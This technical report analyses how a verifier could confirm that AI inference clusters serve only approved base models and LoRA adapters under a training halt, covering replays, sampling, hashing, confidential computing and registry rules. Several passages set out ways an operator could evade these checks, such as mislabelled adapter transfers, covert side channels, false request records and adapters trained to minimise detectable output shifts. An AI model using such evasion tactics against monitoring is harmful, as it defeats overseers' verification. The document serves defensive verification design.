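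An operator could try to bring in an unlisted adapter under a false label. If each request and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, a million of them come to 10 gigabytes, and a 34-megabyte adapter hidden among them would make up 0.34% of the traffic. A random sample of about 900 pieces of traffic would have a 95% chance of including part of the adapter, and checks in the room would reveal numbers where the manifest listed text. An adapter disguised as a customer's encrypted file would be harder to recognise, and the verifier would have to rely on replays to detect its use.

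The operator might also bypass the taps with radio signals or signals on the power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically limit such channels to below kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 140-gigabyte base model would take 35 years to arrive. The 34-megabyte adapter would take about three days, and a rank-1 version of it less than five hours. Limiting the bandwidth therefore works much better against base models than against adapters.

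The location of the operator's storage also matters, because weights may reach the servers over a separate storage network that carries far more data than the links Cankaya would tap by default. The simplest solution is probably to put the storage inside the group's boundary, so each file crosses a tap once on its way into storage.

### Getting the same answer twice

Replays are most useful if they match the original bit for bit. GPUs have a reputation for giving slightly different results each time, and an operator could blame any mismatch on this. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this variation is predictable. Unmodified versions of vLLM and another common library gave identical results whenever the GPU type, software, number format, division of work across GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Two different cards of the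 same type also gave identical results.

Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server runs, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step. The contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference in his tests. The exception was a kernel, used for some 4-bit and 8-bit models, in which many small processors add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Operators would have to avoid such kernels.

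The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs, because Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of a GPU's result, including rounding. He tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, but it isn't yet optimised for speed. Operators could instead use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, but one such set reduced throughput by about 20%.

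To replay a request that used an adapter, the room would also need the adapter's weights, its scaling factor and the kernel that applied it. A kernel such as Punica's groups requests by adapter, so the order in which it adds numbers might depend on how many requests shared each adapter. If so, the operator would have to log the grouping as well as the batch size.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that doesn't require an exact match. The verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room there is in the output for hidden results from other work.

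### Timed questions about memory

Cankaya suggests memory challenges as an optional addition. The verifier queries a machine about a random part of the data it is supposed to hold and times the reply. A server can read its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a slow reply suggests the data is elsewhere. Nobody appears to have shown yet that this method can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

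A correct reply proves that the approved weights are present, but not that other weights are absent. To rule out other weights, the verifier can fill the whole memory with random data and then ask about random parts of it. A machine that had kept a hidden adapter would have no room for all the data. This takes tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its disks, so it suits occasional inspections. It would be particularly useful when the taps are first installed, because the taps can't reveal adapters that were already there.

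### What a clean sample proves

The verifier can replay only a small fraction of requests. If a share p of them break the rules, the chance that n random checks include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of requests break the rules, n random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation when p is about 3/n. If 1,000 checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of requests broke the rules. This result doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, which makes sampling attractive for very large ones.

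Cankaya applies this to an imaginary fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. He assumes that the operator uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the weights. These proofs are extremely slow, taking 803 seconds of GPU time for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. With 100 GPUs, the operator could prove about 11,000 requests a day, enough to show that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules, but that could still be about 4.8 million requests a day.

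The table shows why this is a problem for adapters. Its last column gives the chance that a sample includes at least one request served by an adapter that handles one in a million requests.

| Random checks, all clean | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of sampling the rare adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 10% |
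| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

A verifier that checked 10,000 requests a day would need about 300 days for a 95% chance of sampling this adapter. By then, the operator might have stopped using it. Rarely used adapters are also normal, as the records from Alibaba's image service show.

Checking a random sample of requests limits the total volume of violations. If a thousand unlisted adapters each serve one request in a million, together they serve one in a thousand, and 10,000 checks would almost certainly find at least one. The same number of checks would probably miss a single such adapter, which can matter under a training halt because it may be the only visible product of a forbidden training run.

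### Sampling files and adapters instead

Suppose a cluster handles 10 million requests a day with 1,000 approved adapters, and its taps record 5,000 transfers of adapter files. The operator also has one unlisted adapter, which crosses a tap once and serves ten requests. The verifier can run at most 10,000 checks.

| What the verifier samples | How it uses the checks | Chance of catching the unlisted adapter |
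|---|---|---|
| Requests | Replays 10,000 at random | 1% |
| File transfers | Hashes all 5,000 | 100% if the manifest labels the file as an adapter |
| Adapters | Replays ten requests for each adapter in the manifest | 86% or 0.1%, depending on where the operator hides the requests |

File transfers are the best place to start because there are far fewer of them than requests. Hashing a file also takes much less work than replaying an answer, so the verifier may be able to check every transfer instead of a sample. This would cover rarely used adapters too, since they have to enter the group just as popular ones do. If a cluster kept its adapters in storage outside the group, most loads of adapters not already in the server's memory would also cross a tap, and the verifier could sample those in the same way.

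Sampling by adapter can help if the file went undetected. The operator has to record the ten requests under some approved name. If it chooses an adapter with only 50 requests of its own, replaying ten of that adapter's recorded requests has an 86% chance of including at least one false record. If it chooses an adapter with 100,000 requests, the chance falls to 0.1%. The verifier should therefore replay more requests for popular adapters, and for the base model used alone, because false records are hardest to find there.

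### Can the output reveal the model?

The figures for replays assume that a replay always exposes a wrong adapter. This is reasonable if a replay can reproduce the original computation bit for bit and the operator has recorded enough of it. Several recent methods work without exact replay, but most tests of them have involved larger changes than a swapped adapter.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. Once every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it again, and compares its values with the operator's. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude),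 or if the finer digits differ too much.

Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Swapping in a different model produced at least 125, and adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes its use in a real training run spread across untrusted computers. But Ong and colleagues did not test adapters, and they warn that slight fine-tuning is significantly harder to detect.

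Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the tokens themselves as evidence. A model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many servers then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature setting T, and pick the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If the verifier knows the random seed, it can reproduce the sampling noise and predict the token. When the operator reports a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's score plus noise falls below the predicted token's. Small gaps are probably due to rounding, but many large gaps suggest that the operator ran a different model.

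In the honest runs tested by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change to the precision of the KV cache. A second version, which compares compressed internal values, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. The nine configurations compared differed in hardware, software, precision, temperature and seed, but none involved an adapter.

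*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" many times and averages the probabilities it gives for the first token of its answer. A shift in these averages reveals a change in the model. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. But LoRA changes were hard to detect with this test and with both of the other methods compared in the paper.

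The paper attributes this to how small the changes were. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The adapters were trained very lightly, for at most 512 steps on one example each, with a learning rate about a hundred times lower than is common for LoRA. An adapter trained for a real customer would usually be easier to detect.

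An operator could, however, train an adapter to keep its effects small. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) measures how far adapters shift a model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. One adapter had a divergence of 0.105 per token. Training with a penalty for changing the predictions reduced this to 0.0046. A tester who knew the models with and without the adapter exactly would need roughly 30 tokens to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1 without the penalty, and 650 with it. A verifier who didn't know the hidden adapter would need more.

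Cheap outside tests are still useful for catching crude substitutions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a way to test companies that resell access to models. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents, and the experiments cover 16 models from 10 families. Telling these models apart is much easier than detecting a light adapter on the correct base model.

Exact replay makes adapters easier to detect because it eliminates mismatches caused by rounding. An adapter that changes 2% of tokens produces mismatches about as often as the rounding errors that Karvonen and colleagues had to tolerate. With exact replay, even one wrong token is evidence, and such an adapter has an 87% chance of changing at least one token in a 100-token answer. Comparing internal values is more sensitive still, because an adapter usually alters them even when every token stays the same.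 *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests reducing the computation for such checks by having the operator record the values at the boundaries between blocks of layers, so that the verifier can recompute only the blocks it selects. If an adapter changed one block out of eight, a single random selection would find it one time in eight.

Internal values alone are not enough to show compliance. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator can generate text with one model, run that text through the approved model and submit the values from the second pass. They expect the extra computation to discourage companies that cheat to save money. It would not discourage a state that wants to hide an adapter, so the verifier would also have to check the choice of tokens against a seed that the operator cannot pick after generating the text.

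## Can the checks keep up with the swapping?

A server can keep up if it hashes each adapter once, when the adapter arrives in protected main memory. Hashing an adapter takes much longer than copying it to the GPU, so rehashing it at every swap would cause most of the delay.

### A server with 5,000 adapters

Suppose one server holds a base model with 70 billion weights and 5,000 adapters for it. The example assumes that:

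- each weight takes two bytes, so the base model takes 140 gigabytes
- the base model has the shape of Llama 70B, with 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and key and value matrices that are 1,024 wide
- each adapter has rank 16 and modifies the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in every layer
- the base model stays on eight GPUs, and the confidential VM has about 800 gigabytes of main memory for verified copies of everything
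- one processor core computes SHA-256 at 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
- a copy from main memory to a GPU runs at 50 GB/s over a single link
- customers' requests cause ten adapter loads per second

The last figure is a guess and is probably too high. Punica produced about 440 tokens per second with a model of this size on eight GPUs, or only about four 100-token answers per second.

In each layer, the adapter adds 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers for the query matrix and the same for the output matrix. The key and value matrices are narrower and need 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 each. That makes 819,200 numbers per layer and 65.5 million in all, or 131 megabytes. The 5,000 adapters take up 655 gigabytes.

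| | Hash at every load | Hash once, on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Delay when an adapter moves to the GPU | 68 ms, of which 65 ms is hashing | 3 ms |
| Processor time to hash all 5,000 adapters and the base model | 6.6 minutes on one core, then more at every load | 6.6 minutes on one core |
| Further processor time per day | 15.7 hours on one core | None, unless an adapter leaves memory and returns |

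Hashing adapters at every load would be wasteful but tolerable. It would delay an answer by about two steps of text generation and keep one core busy two-thirds of the time. Doing the same for whole models would be unworkable. Aegaeon switches models in less than a second, and hashing a 14-billion-weight model on one core would add 14 seconds to each switch.

### Are these speeds realistic?

Published measurements support the figure of 2 GB/s for hashing. The OpenBenchmarking result *openssl_dp-st* gives 25.9 GB/s for SHA-256 on a 16-core AMD server processor, or 1.6 GB/s per core. In an older test, Intel measured 0.87 processor cycles per byte when one core hashed several pieces of data at once, which would be 2.9 GB/s at 2.5 GHz.

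The choice of hash function affects hashing speed because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an 8.6-gigabyte model takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a processor, depending on the function, which is about 0.3 GB/s in the slowest case.

The transfer speed is a slightly conservative estimate. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports 55.3 GB/s for large copies to an H100 without confidential mode, and 27 GB/s for 128-kilobyte copies.

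### Keeping verified copies

The loader saves the most work by keeping the read-only copies it has already hashed. When the registry publishes a new allowlist, the loader looks up the stored hashes instead of reading the weights again. The hashes for 5,000 adapters take up 160 kilobytes.

The loader has to keep the weights that passed the check as well as the result. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that a stored result becomes stale if someone changes the model afterwards, and that attackers may target the cache.

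The main drawback of caching is that it uses memory. A server with only 400 gigabytes for adapters could keep about 3,000 of the 5,000, and would have to hash the others, mostly unpopular ones, each time it fetched them. The loader can also put off hashing an adapter until it is first requested, so it never hashes adapters that nobody uses.

### Hashing in parallel and in advance

An ordinary SHA-256 hash processes a file from beginning to end, so extra cores can't speed it up. A Merkle tree lets each core hash a different piece of the file at the same time. At the speed of the 16-core processor above, an adapter would take 5 milliseconds and the base model 5.4 seconds. The server could check its entire stock in about half a minute.

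Files have to be split into small enough pieces to be hashed on many cores at once. Sigstore's model-signing tool has a parallel mode that uses 1-gigabyte pieces. This works well for a 140-gigabyte base model, but a 131-megabyte adapter would fit in one piece and be hashed on a single core. With 1-megabyte pieces, the adapter would be split into about 130. The registry has to fix the piece size in advance, because a different size gives a different root hash.

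A single core can also hash independent pieces faster by interleaving the work. In a 2025 change to Linux, Eric Biggers interleaved the hashing of two 4-kilobyte blocks. This raised throughput by 38% on two recent generations of Intel server processors and by 98% on one of AMD's, but by only 4% on an older Intel generation.

A server can hide the remaining delay by checking adapters before it needs them. S-LoRA already fetches adapters for the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, a single core would have to start hashing an adapter about three steps ahead, and 16 cores would have to start one step ahead. If the adapter comes over a network at 10 gigabits per second, the download takes 105 milliseconds. A core can hash the data faster than it arrives, so the check finishes almost as soon as the download does.

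Checking in advance matters more for whole models. Hashing a model of 14 billion weights on 16 cores takes about 1.1 seconds, which fits within the 3-second turns of Aegaeon's example schedule. A server could therefore check the next model while the current one runs, if it predicts the switch correctly.

| Method | Adapter (131 MB) | Base model (140 GB) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 65 ms | 70 s | Too slow for swapping whole models |
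| Merkle tree on 16 cores | 5 ms | 5.4 s | Occupies cores that other tasks may need |
| Check during prefetch | No added delay | No added delay | The server must predict the request |
| Verified copy in memory | No hashing after the first load | No hashing after the first load | Needs enough protected memory |
| Hash on the GPU | Not measured at this size | Not measured at this size | Uses GPU time; needs trusted GPU software |

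### Hashing on the GPU

A GPU has thousands of small processors and very fast memory, so it can hash many pieces at once. In Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, each GPU thread hashes an 8-kilobyte block, and the GPU then builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. The fastest version reads the weights in place in GPU memory and needed 54 megabytes of extra space for the 8.6-gigabyte model. A version that first gathered the weights into one stretch of memory needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

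With SHA-256, Sentry was up to 52 times faster on an A100 GPU than the standard method on a CPU. The paper's headline figure of 269 times is for SHA-3, which CPUs handle less efficiently. Both comparisons are with software that hashes the model as one sequence, so a Merkle tree on 16 CPU cores would close much of the gap. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

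For an allowlist, Sentry's greater benefit may be that it can check weights after they reach the GPU. Some clusters copy weights there straight from storage, so a loader on the main processor cannot check them. But Sentry relies on the person running the check being honest, which a verifier cannot assume of an operator during a halt. The verifier would need proof that the approved hashing program ran on the GPU and that nothing changed the weights afterwards.

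Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose supplying that proof by combining GPU hashing with attestation. Their framework computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 hashes on Intel GPUs, builds a Merkle tree, and connects to PyTorch so the check runs whenever a program loads a model. If a model is too large for one GPU's memory, the framework hashes it in sections. It also reuses results for parts that several models share.

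Their case for GPUs rests partly on an estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on a CPU. This implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s, close to the figure in the worked example. But elsewhere they say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model can take several minutes, which implies well below 1 GB/s.

The estimate assumes that every variant is a complete model and that nothing runs in parallel. The 16-core processor would need about five and a half hours. If the 10,000 variants were instead 131-megabyte adapters on a shared base, a single core could hash them all in 11 minutes.

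Spoczynski and Melara say their system cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but their text gives no measured timings. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That could apply only to weights already in GPU memory, since by their figures the connection from the main processor carries 32 GB/s, or about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

The framework's GPU hashing and PyTorch connection run on existing machines. Hardware attestation of the check, and protection against tampering with it, must wait for hardware with Intel's TDX Connect, which would create a direct secure channel between a confidential VM and a GPU. Until then, the framework makes checks faster but gives a verifier no more reason to believe the operator.

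### The cost of encrypted transfers

A server has to run in confidential mode to prove what it loads. This slows every copy to the GPU, because a single processor core has to encrypt the weights first. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), both from companies that work on confidential computing, measured the slowdown on recent GPUs. The last column of the table applies their speeds, and the earlier H100 result, to the 131-megabyte adapter.

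| GPU | Source | Normal speed | Confidential mode | Time to copy the adapter in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Tan and colleagues (*PipeLLM*) | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s | 22 ms |
| H200 | Yin and Wang | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | 13 ms |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Not given | About 10 GB/s | 13 ms |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 12 ms |

At 10 GB/s, encryption adds about 10 milliseconds to each load, while hashing takes 65 milliseconds once. By the seventh load of the same adapter, encryption has added more total time than hashing, so it is the larger source of delay for popular adapters.

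Copying the adapter in many pieces also slows loading, because each copy adds a fixed delay in confidential mode. The adapter has 640 small matrices, and copying them separately would take 27 milliseconds at 4.9 GB/s, the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for 256-kilobyte copies. Yin and Wang put the fixed delay as high as 330 microseconds per copy, which would add 0.2 seconds. Packing the matrices into one block, as *MinT* does for other reasons, avoids most of this delay.

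### Swapping whole models in confidential mode

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested model swapping directly in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. They sent requests for three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, to one H100 that could serve only one model at a time. They varied the pattern of requests and the rules for grouping them, and repeated each 20-minute run with confidential mode on and off.

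Without confidential mode, throughput was 45–70% higher and delays were 20–30% shorter. The server answered 50% of requests within 40 seconds in confidential mode and 70% without it. It answered over 90% within 80 seconds in both cases.

The cause was loading, since a model already on the GPU processed requests at the same rate in either mode, and removing a model took no more than 0.01 seconds. Even without confidential mode, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference, mostly because it was waiting for weights. This is an extreme case, since a well-run cluster would try to swap less often. The experiments also didn't include adapters or allowlist checks. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is more recent, but it covers steady service with one model and leaves out swapping.

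Better software can recover much of the loss. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 63-gigabyte (approximately) open model from OpenAI, onto a B300 in confidential mode. The default loader took 287 seconds. Using eight threads cut this to 57 seconds, and an existing fast loader cut it to 36. Their own loader cut it to 8.4 seconds by opening several CUDA contexts, the separate environments that programs use on a GPU. Each context gets its own encrypted channel, so several can copy data at once. Opening and closing eight contexts took about 9 seconds, so the loader prepared them in advance and closed them in the background.

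All these times are from confidential mode, so they don't show how much of the 287 seconds was due to encryption. Hashing would start to matter once loading is faster. One core would need 32 seconds to hash the model, which is minor next to 287 seconds but almost four times the improved loading time. With 16 cores, hashing would take about 2.4 seconds and could overlap with the copying.

PipeLLM instead predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it early. A wrong guess can force the system to encrypt the following blocks again, because each encrypted block carries the next number in a sequence. For models too large for the GPU's memory, confidential mode reduced throughput by as much as 88% without PipeLLM and by less than 20% with it. Adapters should be easier to predict, since the queued requests already include the adapter names.

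Confidential mode also slows the server between swaps, because the processor and GPU constantly exchange small messages. Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses of about 1–3% in well-tuned inference, but 30–40% with some standard settings. Yin and Wang found losses of 13–27% in several tests and closed more than half the gap in one of them by changing one vLLM setting. Even a 3% loss is equivalent to 43 minutes of the whole server's time each day, while hashing the server's full stock once takes one core 6.6 minutes.

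### Logs and signed reports

At ten loads per second, the server would write 864,000 log lines a day, or 173 megabytes at 200 bytes per line. A thousand such servers would produce 173 gigabytes a day. At 2 GB/s, one core could hash a day's logs from all of them in under two minutes, though in practice it would take several times longer because short messages are less efficient to hash.

Signing every load separately would take more storage and computing time. Sentry's signed record for one model takes up 558 bytes, and the GPU needs about 9 milliseconds to sign it. At 864,000 loads a day, that comes to 482 megabytes of records and more than two hours of signing. The running measurement avoids this because one signed quote covers every line written so far. A quote every ten minutes would mean 144 per server per day, or 144,000 for a thousand servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead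 of attestation, so how long these quotes take to produce remains an open question.

If the log recorded an adapter only when it entered or left protected memory, a server that kept all 5,000 adapters there would write about 1 megabyte in total. But the log would no longer show which adapters customers had used.

### What happens when the registry is unreachable?

Contacting the registry before every load could add more delay than the hashing, since a round trip between continents can take 100 milliseconds or more. The loader should instead fetch the list every few minutes and use its own copy in between. Service can then also continue during an outage, for as long as the rules let the loader use an old list.

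No published design appears to specify how long that should be. The table shows how one possible rule would work.

| Adapter | While the last list is valid | After it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Already verified and in memory | Works | Works, or stops after a second deadline |
| On the list but not yet loaded | Loads after the usual check | Refused |
| Approved after the outage began | Refused | Refused |
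| Withdrawn after the outage began | Still works | Same as other adapters in memory or on the list |

A long validity period protects customers from outages but lets withdrawn adapters stay in use. If the list is valid for 24 hours, a withdrawal may take a day to reach every server, or longer if adapters already in memory may keep running after the list expires. The operator could also cause an outage on purpose to delay a withdrawal, so the deadlines have to apply whatever the cause of the outage. The loader has to measure them with a clock that the operator cannot slow down or set back.

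Restarts are the weak point because a restarted VM has no verified copies and no list it can trust. Without a fresh reply from the registry, it should refuse to load anything, including the base model. A long registry outage would then take servers out of service one by one as they crashed or needed maintenance. An attested machine inside the cluster could reduce this risk by keeping the latest list and passing it to restarted servers, along with the time left before it expires.

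The registry can also make outages rarer. Any number of mirrors can distribute the list, because the signature reveals any change to it. Only the service that confirms which version is current needs a signing key online, and the authority could run copies of that service in several places.

For a few critical services, the authority might let the loader accept an unknown adapter during an outage and log it for later review. This would keep the service running, but the verifier would learn of a forbidden adapter only after customers had used it.

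## Who may add a hash, and how fast?

For a commercial cluster, the speed of approving an adapter matters far more than the speed of checking its hash. Looking up a hash is mechanical, as Cankaya notes, but deciding whether it belongs on the list takes judgement. A processor core can hash an adapter in 65 milliseconds, while an approval that took one day would delay it more than a million times longer.

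Under a training halt, the authority can approve an adapter once it establishes that the adapter fits a listed base model and came from training that the agreement allows. It doesn't have to judge whether the adapter is accurate or useful. Testing what each adapter can do would take much longer, and the authority would also need some assurance that the operator later serves the tested version. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing hashes of the weights at training, testing and deployment inside secure hardware, which they expect to be feasible in one to four years.

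Four cases show how much the demands on a registry can differ:

- A bank retrains an adapter every night on the day's transactions and needs it by morning.
- A provider discovers that its model gives dangerous instructions and trains an adapter to stop it.
- A marketplace hosts adapters from thousands of volunteers, many of them anonymous.
- A writing assistant keeps an adapter for each of its million users and updates them all every night.

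Human review is not feasible for the writing assistant. At ten minutes per adapter, one night's updates would occupy more than 20,000 reviewers for a full working day.

### How much computing does a fine-tune take?

In symbols, the earlier rule of thumb for training is

C = 6ND

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. Each weight needs about two operations per token to produce the output and four to work out how the weights should change. If the bank uses a base model with 70 billion weights and 10 million tokens of text, this gives

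6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/2,400 of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of training begins under the draft agreement. A single H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed would finish in about 70 minutes. LoRA needs about a third less computation because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen base weights. Even if the bank trained the same adapter further every night, the total would take six and a half years to reach the threshold.

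These figures support a lighter procedure for ordinary adapters, since an authority looking for large training runs would learn little by reviewing each one. But the authority can't tell from the finished weights how much computation went into training them. An adapter from a run of 10²² FLOP can have the same size and format as the bank's.

Small runs can also add up to a large one, but limiting each company's total would catch ordinary businesses. If each of the 5,000 adapters on the example server took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, together they would take 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, twice the threshold, even if 5,000 unrelated customers had trained them.

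A better approach would be to keep a running total for each adapter of the compute used to train it and every adapter it was built from. After 100 nights, the bank's adapter would total 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while 5,000 unrelated adapters would stay at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ each. If a developer merged several adapters, the new entry would start with the sum of their totals.

A running total needs reliable evidence, which could come from a training program that runs in a confidential VM and signs a receipt with the hashes of the base model and the finished adapter, and the number of tokens processed. The program would also have to choose the adapter's starting weights, or load them from a listed adapter, so that the developer couldn't begin with weights from an undeclared run. Choosing them is easy with LoRA, which normally starts with the matrix B set to zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect. *Trustworthy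 AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which each fine-tuned model is cryptographically tied to the verified state of the model before it.

For adapters without a receipt, auditors could repeat the training. Scher and Thiergart mention rerunning parts of a training run and comparing the hash of the resulting weights. Repeating 100 fine-tunes a day, each like the bank's, would occupy only about five H100s. The developer would have to keep the training data and record enough detail for auditors to reproduce the weights bit for bit.

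Computation is also an imperfect measure of what an adapter has learned. A developer can train an adapter with little computation on text from a much stronger model, and the formula doesn't count the computation that went into that model.

### Five admission rules

No published work appears to compare admission rules for adapters, so the judgements in the table are analysis rather than reported findings.

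| Rule | Bank's nightly fine-tune | Urgent safety fix | Community marketplace | Adapter for every user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every entry | Out of date before approval | Delays the repair | Long backlog | Impossible |
| Immediate registration, later audit | Works | Works | Weak against anonymous uploaders | Works if automated |
| Licensed firms sign their own | Works if the bank or its provider has a licence | Works | Marketplace must vouch for strangers | Works if automated |
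| Approval by class | Works with proof of computation | Works for an adapter, not for a new base model | Works only for adapters with good records | Works with proof of computation |
| Private entries | Protects the bank's business | May hide a fix that others need | Little benefit for public files | Protects users |

**Review of every entry** suits base models, since a cluster may serve only a hundred or so. For adapters, it would cause the most harm when a repair is urgent, because the dangerous version would still be on the list and the servers would not load the fix until it was approved. Until then, the provider could filter answers or return to an earlier listed version, neither of which requires new weights.

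Even a quick decision on the fix might not be enough. If the provider repaired the base model, the model's hash would change, and every adapter entry that listed the old base would need an update. If the provider instead placed a safety adapter on top of its customers' own adapters, each pair would be a new combination. A registry that forbids combinations by default would then need 5,000 new entries at once for the example server. It should be able to issue these automatically, with a short expiry date and a later review.

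**Immediate registration** would let an operator submit a hash with a signed declaration of the base model, the training data and the computation used. The registry would issue an entry within seconds and audit a random share later. If it audited 5% of entries, a bank that registered a forbidden adapter every night would have a 95% chance of having one audited within 59 nights, but a developer who registered only one would have a 95% chance of escaping. The authority should therefore audit new applicants and adapters with high running totals more often.

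Operators would have to keep every adapter until the authority had chosen its sample. At 131 megabytes each, a million adapters take up 131 terabytes, so the authority should choose within a day or so and let operators delete the rest.

**Licensed signing** has a commercial precedent in Apple's rules for adapters on its devices. Apple lets developers train and locally test adapters for its built-in model without special permission, but they must request an entitlement before deploying one in an app. An allowlist would likewise control use rather than training.

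A licence identifies who is responsible for an entry, and its holder can sign at any hour. But under an agreement between rival states, the licensed firm may itself be under suspicion. A government that wanted to cheat could also order its firms to sign a forbidden adapter. Licences would work better alongside audits than in place of them.

Anonymous uploads make both licences and declarations harder to use. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked ten public adapters from Hugging Face before experiments on combining them. Two of the six adapters for a Llama model failed, as did two of the four for a Mistral model. A version check caught both Mistral failures. Ten hand-picked adapters are too few to estimate a failure rate, but these results suggest that an automatic check at upload could remove some bad entries before anyone spent time on them.

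The company that serves a community adapter should sign the declaration, because the authority can find and penalise that company. The company could wait to register each adapter until a customer first requests it. If use is as concentrated as in Alibaba's image service, many adapters would never need an entry.

**Approval by class** might cover any adapter trained with less than 10²¹ FLOP on a listed base model. If servers applied this rule directly, they would have to accept hashes they had never seen, with no way to tell how much training each adapter had received. A registry could instead check the conditions automatically and issue an ordinary entry for each adapter, so that servers would still match exact hashes.

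**Private entries** control how much other people can see, not who approves a hash, so a registry could combine them with any of the other rules.

The authority could use different rules for different submissions. The table shows one possible division, with target times rather than measured ones.

| Submission | Procedure | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter below 10²¹ FLOP with a signed training receipt | Automatic entry | Seconds |
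| Adapter below 10²¹ FLOP with only a declaration | Automatic entry with early expiry and more frequent audits | Seconds |
| Adapter at or above 10²¹ FLOP | Review of its training history, including any approval that the agreement requires | Days |
| New base model | Full review by both states | Weeks |

All the FLOP figures here are running totals. The limit of 10²¹ equals about 240 fine-tunes like the bank's. It is a tenth of the draft's threshold, which leaves room for errors and understatement. Three of the four cases could then usually get an entry in seconds. The marketplace would get fast entries only for adapters with a known history and a company willing to take responsibility for them.

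### Transparency logs

Automatic entries create a new risk, because a corrupt official or someone with a stolen key could quietly add a forbidden model. A transparency log makes such additions visible. It stores the hash of every entry in a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the root.

Suppose the log has four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄. As before, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The root is

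R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

After two more entries, it becomes

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(h₅ ‖ h₆))

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, it consists of h₄, H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and H(h₅ ‖ h₆). A server that knows h₃ can combine it with these values and compare the result with the signed root R₆.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one. An inspector who saved R₄ needs only H(h₅ ‖ h₆) to calculate R₆. If the log's operator had changed or deleted any of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the operator's published R₆.

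The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each inspector. The guarantee in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore depends on people preserving the roots and exporting them outside the log. Under a halt, inspectors from both states could compare roots every few minutes and add their own signatures. Servers would reject any root without signatures from both states.

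Sigstore, the project behind the model-signing tool described earlier, already keeps a log of this kind. A developer gets a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and the log stores the certificate with the signature. According to Sigstore, this helps companies notice if a rogue insider releases a model in their name. Tinfoil checks the weights on its servers against expected values from a Sigstore bundle. A registry's log would also have to record who approved each model and under which rule.

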